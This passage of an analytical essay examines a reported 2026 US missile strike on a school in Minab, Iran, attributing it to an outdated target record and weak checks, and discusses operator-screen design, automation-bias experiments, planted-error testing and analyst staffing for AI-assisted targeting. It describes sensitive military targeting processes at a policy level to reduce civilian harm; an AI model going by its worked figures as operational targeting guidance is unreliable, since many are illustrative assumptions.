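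The military also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the AP that people there knew the list was out of date. A correct no-strike list could have exposed the wrong entry in the target database, because the same building would have appeared in both.

### The checks before the strike

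Former military leaders told Albergotti that Minab was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers normally recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The time pressure was therefore much lower than for the Patriot crews.

However, these people seem to have worked from the same record. Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification would not have discovered the error. If the planner and the commander relied on the same entry, their approval added almost nothing to the lawyer's.

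Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, might have brought in other sources. American doctrine requires current data and a review of intelligence from all sources, according to Just Security, but The Decoder describes vetting as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting. Even if someone did, vetters who looked only at the target database and its pictures could have repeated the earlier reviewers' error.

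Software could also compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Albergotti reports that reviewers commonly requested this comparison when they noticed an anomaly. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. The practice makes sense if analysts are good at noticing anomalies, but reviewers who feel sure of an outdated record are the least likely to request the comparison that could show them it is outdated.

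Staff who worked to prevent civilian harm might have provided another check. Hegseth's cuts to the Civilian Protection Center stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, according to Bryant. A former Pentagon official told the AP that the strike was a natural result of such changes. The cuts probably removed one chance to identify the school, but they can't fully explain the strike. The building had been a school for at least six years when the center was created in late 2022, and the database was still wrong when the cuts came.

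The military also seems to have been slow to learn from the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed the intelligence review that would normally follow. According to Crust News, the same CNN report said that nobody had ordered the review. The command did interview service members involved in the strike for its own inquiry.

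### Did people or software make the mistake?

Albergotti's sources blamed people in March, as did much of the early reporting. Just Security reported that officials thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error, though investigators were looking into that possibility. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in selecting the target, and that the evidence pointed to old data and the targeting process.

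A different account appeared in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline overstates this, because AI was one of four factors and the Pentagon has not publicly assigned blame. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg described reliance on AI among some Central Command staff.

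The two accounts are compatible. The officials quoted in March were mostly explaining where the error began, in a record that people had failed to correct. Overreliance on AI could explain why nobody caught the error later.

Maven probably handled the Minab target at some stage. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports that the software supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to choosing a missile. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and takes fixed sites from existing lists. On that account, people nominated the school, and the software then processed the nomination.

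Just Security warns that software in this position could give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". That could happen if a map used the same color to outline a building the DIA classified long ago and one an analyst confirmed yesterday. The concern is plausible, but no public evidence shows what the Minab entry looked like in Maven.

It also matters what staff believed the software was checking. If they assumed it would warn them about stale intelligence, but it had no such function, the lack of a warning would not have been evidence that the intelligence was current. Similarly, the lack of radar detections in the first minutes of Petrov's alarm was not evidence that the alarm was false. Palantir would bear much more responsibility if it had led staff to expect a warning than if they had simply guessed. The inquiry's interviews may settle this, but the Pentagon would have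 to release them.

Palantir denies that its software chooses targets. Shyam Sankar, its chief technology officer, told CBS on October 11 that AI picking the targets is "not what's happening", and described targeting as a process. According to Stan, Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours.

If those 50 people worked 40 hours a week, they spent an average of four hours on each strike. One person with AI would spend about 14 seconds. Sankar was describing how a force plans strikes, so the time saved may not have been spent checking intelligence. Still, people who spent hours on a target had some chance to notice that it looked wrong, even if checking it was not their job. His answer may be right about who selects targets, but it leaves open how much checking remains when the work goes this fast.

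Former officials assessed the war as a whole similarly in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, saying that AI-supported systems had largely done what developers programmed them to do, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. A system can work as designed and still fail to catch a mistake because nobody designed a check for it.

### What each remedy needed

Several sources of evidence did not contain the database's mistake, including the analyst's note, recent satellite images and the school's years-long presence online. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. But the operators seem to have had no practical access to this independent evidence. The table lists what a person or a machine would have needed to use it in time.

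| Remedy | What it needed | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's 2019 note | A link to the target database, and someone obliged to resolve the conflict | Reviewers dismiss the note as old or mistaken |
| A fresh look by an analyst | A recent image, and a question that did not assume the answer | The analyst sees a walled site beside a base |
| A warning about the record's age | The date of the evidence behind the entry | So many old entries carry the warning that staff ignore it |
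| Automatic comparison of images | Pictures from before and after the conversion | The software reports a new fence but not a new use |
| A search of public maps and listings | An accurate match between the listing and the building | Staff attribute the listing to a neighboring building |

The note would have been the easiest remedy, because it required no drone and no extra time on the morning of the strike. A link between the two systems could have brought it to the planners at any point in seven years. A rule against striking any building listed as a school in one record and a base in another would then have forced someone to check. However, some notes will be wrong, and each of these will delay a strike until someone resolves the conflict.

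Re-examining every target would have taken more work but was probably still possible. If all of the roughly 1,000 first-day targets were fixed sites and an analyst needed half an hour for each, the work would take about 500 hours, which 32 analysts could finish in two eight-hour shifts each. The list had also existed long before the war, so staff could have started months earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

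Evidence from the morning of the strike would have been harder to use than evidence gathered during planning. The sky over Minab was clear, according to the AP, and live video might have shown children leaving with their parents. But the force would have needed a camera over that building on the first morning of a war, someone watching the video, and a way to stop the strike before the missiles arrived. With evidence gathered during planning, the force could have taken the school off the target list without any of these.

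### Could a machine have caught it?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. He suggests that a closer look at satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. The argument is convincing for a machine that makes those checks but weak for AI in general, since the strike went ahead in a campaign where Maven supported almost every attack.

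A better estimate of uncertainty from the old record alone would have helped only crudely. Suppose that 1 percent of military buildings change use each year, and that the entry for the school relied on evidence from 2013. A machine given both figures would report about an 88 percent chance that the building was still military. A commander who required 95 percent would have rejected the target, but also every other building whose evidence was more than about five years old. That could be a large part of the target list, given how out of date the database seems to have been. Someone would then have needed newer evidence to decide which of those buildings were still bases.

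The machine would also have had to check the date of the evidence rather than the date of the last review. If one of the several reviews had reset the entry's "last reviewed" field, the record could have looked recent even though its evidence was old. The public reports don't show whether this happened. To avoid this problem, a database has to store the date of the evidence separately from the date when someone last approved the entry.

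An automatic check against public sources would have had a much better chance of preventing the strike. According to The Decoder, targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. If the software flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets, analysts spending half an hour on each would need 25 hours to examine the 50 flagged buildings, compared with 500 hours to examine every target.

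The difficult part would be matching the listing to the right building. The school and the base shared a compound, according to the AP's assessment of satellite images and maps, so a pin on a public map might sit between them. The software could miss the school if it ignored pins that were slightly off, but accepting any nearby pin would flag many real targets close to schools. Staff would also have needed to run the search before the war or save copies of the pages, because Iran shut down its internet on the opening day. Since an enemy could register a false school at a real base, a listing should prompt a closer look instead of removing the target automatically.

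This remedy would have supported both positions in the dispute. It is a better machine output, but it would have worked because the machine added evidence missing from the target database. If the software had used the listing only to adjust a score, the operator might have seen the score fall to 80 percent without learning why. A message that a public map showed a primary school at the site would have given the operator a reason to refuse this target.

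Palantir has since begun to emphasize civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Software that re-reviewed old intelligence would be a sensible part of that, but at Minab its value would have depended on which records it could read. With access only to the DIA's entry, it could have warned that the entry was old but could not have found the school. With access to the 2019 note, it could have shown planners that an analyst had already identified the school.

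## What should the operator's screen show, and in what order?

The note identifying the Minab building as a school could have stopped the strike only if someone had seen it in time and taken it seriously. Screen design affects both. Suppose it is 7:00 a.m. and a vision model has found a long vehicle beside a warehouse in a satellite image taken at 6:10. A scout passed the warehouse at 6:40 and radioed a report, and a drone filmed it at 6:50, but the model used neither source. The table describes two screens for this nomination. The evidence screen is based on the view that an operator needs independent evidence, and the uncertainty screen on the view that well-reported uncertainty is enough.

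| Step | Evidence screen | Uncertainty screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The satellite image, without a box or label | "Missile launcher, 70 percent" |
| 2 | The date and provenance of each source | Other possible labels: fuel truck 25 percent, crane 5 percent |
| 3 | The drone video and the scout's report | Reasons for doubt: deep shadow, an unusual angle, an image 50 minutes old |
| 4 | A form for the operator's own judgment | A recommendation to collect more |
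| 5 | The model's label and probability, then the decision | The decision |

An image without a label lets operators form their own impression, but they still know that the vehicle is on the screen because the model nominated it. A force could mix in vehicles that the model had rejected, so that appearing on the screen no longer suggested a target, but operators would have to spend time on each one. The uncertainty screen is quicker because it starts with the label. Its "70 percent" would mean more if the screen added that 140 of the last 200 vehicles with similar scores had been launchers.

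The list of sources shows that the video is 40 minutes newer than the satellite image. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* includes provenance among the things operators need to understand to control an AI system. The list can also show which sources the model used, but only if the software records the model's inputs. Without that record, the screen could present evidence the model had already used as an independent check.

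The operator can use the alternative labels to decide what to look for, such as the hoses on a fuel truck. But the right label may not be among them. For example, the vehicle could be a water-well drilling rig with its mast folded along its back, in which case the scout may simply have seen people drilling.

Each reason for doubt suggests a remedy, such as another angle when there is shadow or a new image when the current one is old. But the software can list only the weaknesses its developers designed it to detect, and an operator who always follows its recommendation lets it determine how much evidence is enough. The evidence screen leaves that decision to the operator but doesn't help them make it.

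### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the order of steps directly in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They had 150 people in Spain each judge three defendants, based on seven witness statements per case. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. About half the participants gave their own judgment before they saw the rating. The others had to confirm or change the rating before giving a judgment.

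On the third defendant, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating gave the answer that the testimony supported, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw the rating first. But once the people who had judged first saw the rating and could confirm or change their answer, only 43.2 percent gave the right one. That was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2 percent at the same step.

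So judging first protected the first judgment but not the final one. However, only 10 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up agreeing with the machine. Another 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option. This difference is important for targeting because an operator who moves from "not a launcher" to "unsure" has not approved a strike, as long as "unsure" means that the force waits.

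A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer testimony, had a similar result. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the machine's rating put the probability of guilt at 18% on average, and those who had already seen its wrong rating put it at 28%. After both groups had seen the machine's ratings, about three in ten people in each group were right about all three cases the machine got wrong.

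Judging first can also make people less accurate when the machine is right. In the first experiment, 63.2 percent of those who saw the rating first were right about both of the other defendants, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged first. There was no such difference in the second experiment.

The participants were not legal professionals, but experts also revise their answers toward a machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's figure and then moved about halfway toward it. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average is the best estimate when two sources are equally accurate and err independently. But the experts seemed to move further under time pressure, when they had less time to judge whether the AI was right.

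The West Point cadets who identified aircraft also judged each picture before they saw any advice. This may partly explain why they so rarely switched to a wrong answer, but Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first.

If operators' final decisions drift toward the machine's, a force should keep their first judgments. Agudo and colleagues suggest that people judge first, the AI then gives a second opinion, and a third party settles any disagreement. In their first experiment, at least 66 percent of the wrong ratings would have gone to the third party. About 41 percent of the correct ones would have gone too, if the two correct cases were equally hard and people's mistakes on them were unrelated. With a machine wrong five times in 100, the third party would receive at least three of the five errors, but also about 39 correct nominations. Trained analysts would probably raise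 far fewer false disagreements, but someone would still have to resolve them. This design also doesn't help when the operator and the machine make the same mistake.

### One score or several

Both screens have to summarize, and a summary can hide the detail that would expose an error. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people, mostly students, use a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. Some saw a single matching score for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had not recognized. Participants could discover these errors only by opening an applicant's details.

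The extra detail in the summary made no significant difference to how many suitable applicants people chose. People with the single score chose 4.17 on average for the first job and 4.26 for the second, compared with 4.28 and 4.43 for people with three ratings. People with the single score spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds instead of 181 for the first job) and checked the applicants' details about as much as the others did. Kupfer and colleagues recommend less aggregated data, but their results hardly support this. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement.

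People who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Careful people may do both, so this doesn't prove that the checking helped. But it suggests that a designer should worry less about how many scores are on the card than about whether operators open the image behind it. Separate scores could still be useful in targeting if they measured different things. A single "target score" of 85 could hide the fact that the model's confidence was high for the truck but low for its driver.

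People who had read a warning that the system could make errors opened about 15 detailed pages for the first job, compared with eight in the control group. They chose no better but rated their decisions more highly. Reminding people that they were legally responsible for the decision had no significant effect on their checking or their choices. A banner telling operators to verify every target might therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate.

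### What a check costs

People may also skip a check because it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers just as often when the AI explained its answer as when it didn't. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, explanations reduced overreliance. Overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when people could earn more for a correct answer.

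Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so overreliance is partly a choice that designers can influence. An operator is more likely to read two lines of text from a scout than to listen to a recording, and more likely to watch a ten-second clip of the warehouse than an hour of drone video. But the person or program that cuts the clip also determines what the operator doesn't see.

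Disagreeing with a system can also take more work than agreeing. Agudo and colleagues modeled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official who changes its rating needs a second person to validate the change. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2 percent of the time, although about 18 percent of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The extra step may not be the reason, but a targeting screen shouldn't make refusal harder than approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that auditors examine a sample of the agreements.

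The evidence screen could easily take too long. Suppose an operator needs 25 seconds for the image, 15 for the dates, 45 for a short video, 15 for the scout's report, 10 for the form and 15 to compare the result with the model's answer. The total is 125 seconds, but the Army's goal would allow 72. If the uncertainty screen takes 20 seconds, a hurried staff will prefer it, or use the evidence screen and skip the video.

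A force could combine the screens by sorting nominations by the model's confidence, much as the Swedish breast-screening system sorted scans by risk. If the least certain 30 percent went to the evidence screen, the average time per nomination would be about 52 seconds. Adding a random tenth of the rest would raise it to 59. Operators at the evidence screen wouldn't know whether a nomination was there because the model was uncertain or because it was picked at random, so they could still judge it before seeing the model's answer. The force could use the random cases to estimate roughly how many confident errors get through, but nine-tenths of those errors would still go unchecked.

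How much checking a machine needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of the first system's work and 29.6 percent of the second's. Presumably, the second was better at singling out the cases that needed review.

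Official requirements give designers little guidance on time. Boardman and McNeish reproduce sample requirements from a NATO research group, under which a system must provide "sufficient time" to understand the situation and make an informed decision. Each project must decide how long that is, and one that chose 20 seconds would in effect rule out the evidence screen.

### When the system asks for more information

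The most detailed public design for a screen that requests more evidence is in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. The paper works through three imaginary scenarios with mock-up screens.

In one scenario, a submarine's periscope camera picks up a boat that the software can't classify as military or civilian. A warning shows both possibilities and the consequences of a wrong choice. The officer opens a heat map of the pixels that influenced each label, zooms in on the bow and recognizes a whaling harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision. In a test on a real photograph of a whaling ship, the leading labels were a civilian training ship at 28 percent and a patrol boat at 20 percent.

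The uncertainty output is useful here because it draws the officer's attention to a hard case. But the officer resolves the case by looking at the image and knowing what a harpoon is, so they need parts of both screens. If the model had assigned a 95 percent probability to a patrol boat, the officer might have had no warning.

In the second scenario, an aircraft watches the area around a military camp. The software detects a group of people but can't tell whether they are playing, running or digging, and it reports that it needs more information. The officer points a camera at them and sees children at play. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB add that the officer may also hear from a scout by radio, outside the system, and can act on that report against the software's advice. The scout's report is the clearest form of independent access, but the screen has no place to record it. Unless someone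 writes it down, neither the next shift nor a later inquiry will know about it.

In the third scenario, a chat assistant suggests sending a drone to look at an armored vehicle near a school. Software on the drone analyzes the new footage, and the assistant reports wounded soldiers and no valid target. The footage is new evidence, but the operator receives only the machine's conclusion about it. A button that tasks a sensor should therefore return the footage as well as the conclusion. No operators tried any of these screens, so the scenarios show what a designer could build but not whether it would work.

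Operators may also be reluctant to press such a button. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, choosing questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, people without AI declined 35 percent of the questions, while people who were automatically shown the AI's answer declined 1 percent. Paying for right answers and deducting money for wrong ones raised this to only 7 percent. In another experiment, people with access to AI were right about a third as often as people without it, but their average confidence was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

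The film experiments suggest a possible problem with the uncertainty screen, which shows a label before offering the option to wait. It might be better to ask operators whether they have enough evidence before showing them the model's answer. However, the AI in the experiments supplied answers, whereas the uncertainty screen would recommend waiting, which might counteract the effect. The experiments also used film trivia, so their results may not apply to decisions to kill.

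An operator will sometimes press the button and get nothing, because the drone is busy or clouds cover the warehouse. The software needs a rule for these cases. If the nomination goes ahead when the request expires, the button will have delayed the strike without adding a check.

### Looking for a reason to refuse

More evidence helps only if operators look for the part that could prove the nomination wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks rather than ones designed to reveal errors. In targeting, replaying the video to confirm that the vehicle is still there would be a generic check, while looking for a drilling crew could show that the nomination is wrong.

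A screen could encourage diagnostic checks by having operators write down what they would expect to see if the vehicle were not a launcher. Software could then search the video, recent reports and public maps for those signs. Operators should see the original material for anything it finds, because otherwise they would be relying on the software's output alone.

The screen should also state how often a search for contrary evidence succeeds, or operators will read too much into "no contrary evidence found." Suppose the search finds signs of civilian use for 30 percent of civilian vehicles and mistakenly reports them for 2 percent of launchers. If the probability that a vehicle is a launcher was 70 percent before the search, finding a sign should cut it to about 13 percent, but finding nothing should raise it only to about 77 percent. The search also can't test an explanation that neither the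 operator nor the software has proposed.

### Planting errors on purpose

A force cannot tell from any of these designs whether its operators catch mistakes. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with direct tests of whether people notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. A checklist could confirm that the screen has a refuse button, but the force would need a test to learn whether operators use it when they should.

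Airports already run such tests on baggage screeners. Software occasionally inserts an image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare, gives screeners feedback they would rarely get otherwise, and measures their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners learn at once that the threat they spotted was a test, and that those whose monthly results are too low have to take remedial training.

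A targeting system could similarly insert nominations with known mistakes, such as an ordinary truck labeled as a launcher. The force would know what each of these targets really was, which it often can't establish for real strikes. If one nomination in 50 were a planted error, an operator who took 72 seconds per nomination would need 100 hours to see 100 planted errors. A team of 20 would need five hours. If the team caught 80 of the 100, its true detection rate would probably be between 71 and 87 percent.

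Planting errors might also make operators more alert to real ones. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss rare targets partly because they become less willing to report one, which also reduces their false alarms. Making errors more common could reverse both changes, so operators might catch more errors but also refuse more correct nominations.

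A force could use the same planted errors to compare the uncertainty screen with the evidence screen. For a fair comparison, the planted errors would need the same spread of confidence as the model's real errors, because the uncertainty screen gives operators almost no help with confident mistakes. The evidence screen would also need video and reports that match each false label, and these are much harder to fake convincingly than the label itself.

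Some inserted X-ray images look artificial, which makes them easier to spot, and a doctored satellite image could have the same flaw. Test designers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of. Test data can also be mistaken for real data, as in 1979, when it put a Soviet attack on NORAD's screens. The software would have to stop a planted nomination from reaching a weapon even if the operator approved it, and keep it out of every database that other units use.

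## What would each position require of a military force?

Both screens require people and equipment. Suppose a force receives 1,000 nominations a day. An analyst might need two hours to check one nomination against independent evidence by finding a recent image, asking for drone video or a ground report, and comparing the results. Reviewing only the label, the uncertainty output and the machine's image might take five minutes.

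| Policy | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour independent check of every nomination | 2,000 | 250 |
| Five-minute review of every nomination | 83 | About 10 |
| Two hours for a fifth, five minutes for the rest | 467 | About 58 |

Covering 250 shifts a day would take 350 analysts working five days a week. If each cost $200,000 a year, the annual total would be $70 million. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Finding 350 trained analysts would be harder, and they would have to compete for the same drones.

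A thousand a day is also a high rate. American forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day in the first 38 days of the Iran war, and checking each for two hours would take about 86 shifts. A force could reduce the number of shifts by checking only the nominations a commander intends to strike.

The number of analysts limits the tempo. If only 30 were on duty each day, they could review all 1,000 nominations briefly but check only about 80 of them in depth. The force would then have to approve fewer targets or accept shallower checks, and a commander should decide which before the war starts.

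### Who chooses the fifth?

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. A random fifth would contain about 10 of the mistakes. A fifth chosen by the machine for lowest confidence might contain 35, so letting the machine choose works well as long as its scores are sound.

Now suppose the enemy builds decoys that the model labels as launchers with high confidence, and 40 more nominations become mistakes. None of these is in the fifth that the machine picks. The analysts still find 35 mistakes a day, so they can't tell from their results that the total has risen from 50 to 90.

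To guard against this, a force could let the machine pick 150 nominations and draw 50 more at random from the other 850. If those 850 normally contain 18 mistakes, the random checks would find about seven a week. With the decoys, they would find about 24, enough for the staff to notice that something had changed.

Commanders could also require a full check of certain targets regardless of their score, such as any building whose evidence is more than a year old. Software can apply such a rule, but the rule reflects a person's decision about which mistakes matter most.

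### What independent access needs

Analysts need imagery to check a target. If 200 nominations a day each need 20 minutes of new drone video, the force needs about 67 hours of filming a day. Six drones could provide this if each spent 12 hours a day over the area and lost no time flying between targets. In practice, the force would need more drones, and commanders also want them to find new targets and protect troops. Satellites can cover fixed buildings deep in enemy territory, but they pass at set times, and cloud blocks their optical cameras.

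The video also has to reach the analyst. Twenty minutes of video at four megabits per second would take 80 minutes to arrive over a one-megabit-per-second link. A 30-second clip would take two minutes, and a label with a percentage would arrive almost at once. A unit with a poor connection may therefore end up relying on the machine's outputs whatever its policy is.

Ground observers are few and their work is dangerous, so a force should probably save them for cases where the target's status is in doubt.

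Linking databases costs less than flying drones and can help with every target in them. In 2018, Toh and Ayoub note, the Pentagon admitted that its "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems" were holding it back. Eight years later, the planners of the Minab strike still had no access to the analyst's note about the school. The links also need to show where each report came from, so that staff don't count one report several times.

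The checkers also need a separate reporting line. An analyst whose boss is responsible for keeping up the pace of strikes has a reason to let doubtful nominations through. An independent team could report directly to the commander and have the power to hold a nomination until someone answers its objection. But because nobody blames this team for missed targets, it may be too cautious and hold too many nominations.

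The United States has been cutting the staff closest to this role. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and two current officials said it still had nine. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive".

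Even at full strength, the center could not have checked every target. Forty people could make 160 two-hour checks a day, and nine could make 36. Its work was useful mainly because it applied to many targets at once, such as through no-strike lists and the training it gave to 212 people from military commands and other agencies.

Meanwhile, a March memo makes the Maven software a program of record, which gives it more stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

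Software may replace some of the lost work. The center's remaining staff developed an AI assistant that analyzes data about civilians in an area. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed for a civilian assessment by 97 percent, according to The Intercept, which would reduce an eight-hour job to about 15 minutes. If the assistant uses information that the targeting models never had, it could be a real second source. But a force would need to know how often the assistant misses a school, as well as how fast it works.

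### What reliance on outputs needs

A force that relies on the machine's outputs has to check the system instead of each target, starting with field tests. If a system makes no mistakes in about 300 cases with known answers, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate in similar cases is below 1 percent. They need a separate result for each set of conditions. Testing five types of target in desert and forest, by day and by night, means 20 combinations and about 6,000 cases.

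The tests also have to include the operators. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how the models perform in hierarchies under time pressure, or about whether staff rely on them too much. An exercise with planted errors could measure this. But Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its testing of major weapons systems. They also question whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to monitor software that contractors own.

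After the tests, staff have to watch for changes in the machine's error rate. Suppose the machine is normally wrong 5 percent of the time, and new camouflage doubles this. Staff who check 50 random nominations a day would find about five mistakes a day instead of two or three, which could easily be chance. After a week they would have found about 35 instead of 17 or 18, and could be fairly sure that something was wrong. By then the machine would have made about 350 extra mistakes across all its nominations. With 200 checks a day, two days would be enough. An abrupt failure, like the one in the Air Force test where accuracy fell to 25 percent, would show up on the first day even with 50 checks.

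Each of these checks needs evidence that the machine did not supply. A force that checked 50 nominations in depth and spent five minutes on each of the other 950 would need about 22 shifts a day, far fewer than 250 but twice as many as for brief reviews alone. Relying on outputs therefore reduces the need for other sources but doesn't remove it.

Recalibration depends on finding out what the targets really were. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after the use of 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept. He also said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the war. As with the strikes in Somalia, the official count would leave developers almost no errors to learn from.

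Records of when staff used AI matter too. The Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without that information, nobody can calculate the machine's error rate, even if investigators confirm every death. The Pentagon also stopped work on a central database of civilian harm last year. The cuts to civilian-harm staff hurt both a force that relies on machine outputs and one that wants independent checks, because those staff supply the facts developers need to correct the scores.

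Finally, someone needs the authority to halt the system and a written threshold for doing so. A commander has strong reasons to wait for more data during a campaign, so an officer outside the strike chain might be a better choice. The halt could cover only one type of target or one sensor.

A halt is realistic only if the force can work without the software. A targeting cell that has gone from 2,000 people to 20 can't return to manual methods quickly, and its commander may keep using a faulty system because the alternative is to stop striking. So a force that relies on machine outputs needs a reserve of analysts who still practice reading raw imagery.

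### Four kinds of engagement

The time available for a check varies enormously, so one rule for all nominations would be either too strict or too loose.

| Engagement | Time for a check | Independent evidence within reach | What reliance on outputs requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Days or years | New images, other databases, public records | A score that reflects the age of the evidence |
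| Strike on a moving target | Minutes or hours | Drone video, intercepts, scouts | A score that changes as new data arrive |
| Missile defense | Seconds or minutes | A second sensor, transponders, flight plans | Tests that include friendly aircraft |
| Drone with a jammed video link | None after the link fails | What the operator saw beforehand | Onboard software that abandons a doubtful target |

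Skipping an independent check is hardest to justify for planned strikes on fixed sites. Global Security Review, which defends the military's use of AI, describes a process in which analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders decide. That process can work if the reviewers use different sources, which they apparently did not do at Minab.

A check on a moving target is useful only if it ends before the target leaves. If a launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes, a two-hour check is in effect a decision not to strike. The force needs a drone nearby when the nomination arrives, and it has to keep the launcher in view until the strike. If the launcher goes under a bridge and a similar vehicle comes out, the earlier evidence may not apply to that vehicle.

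In missile defense, operators have no time to look for evidence, so engineers have to build in a second source beforehand, as the American two-sensor rule does for missile warning. The case for relying on the machine is stronger here than for most strikes, because a delay can kill the people under the missile and because an incoming drone has no crew. Ukraine has tested an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process of bringing down a Shahed, a Russian long-range attack drone, after an operator selects the target, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. The operator's choice still matters wherever friendly aircraft are flying, as in 2003, when Patriot crews shot down friendly planes.

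### When jamming cuts the link

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot by radio, and both sides in Ukraine jam the signal. In newer designs, the pilot picks a target in the camera image, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies on by itself if the link fails. A Ukrainian soldier who hit a tank this way said it would have been impossible without the extra guidance, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that the technology came into wide use in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on drones with a range of about 150 miles.

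A pilot who has seen the tank on video has already judged the target, so jamming only prevents the pilot from noticing a later change and aborting. How much this matters depends on how far the drone is from the tank when the link fails. At 200 kilometers an hour, a drone covers one kilometer in 18 seconds and ten in three minutes. Not much can change around a tank in 18 seconds, but in three minutes a bus could pull up beside it.

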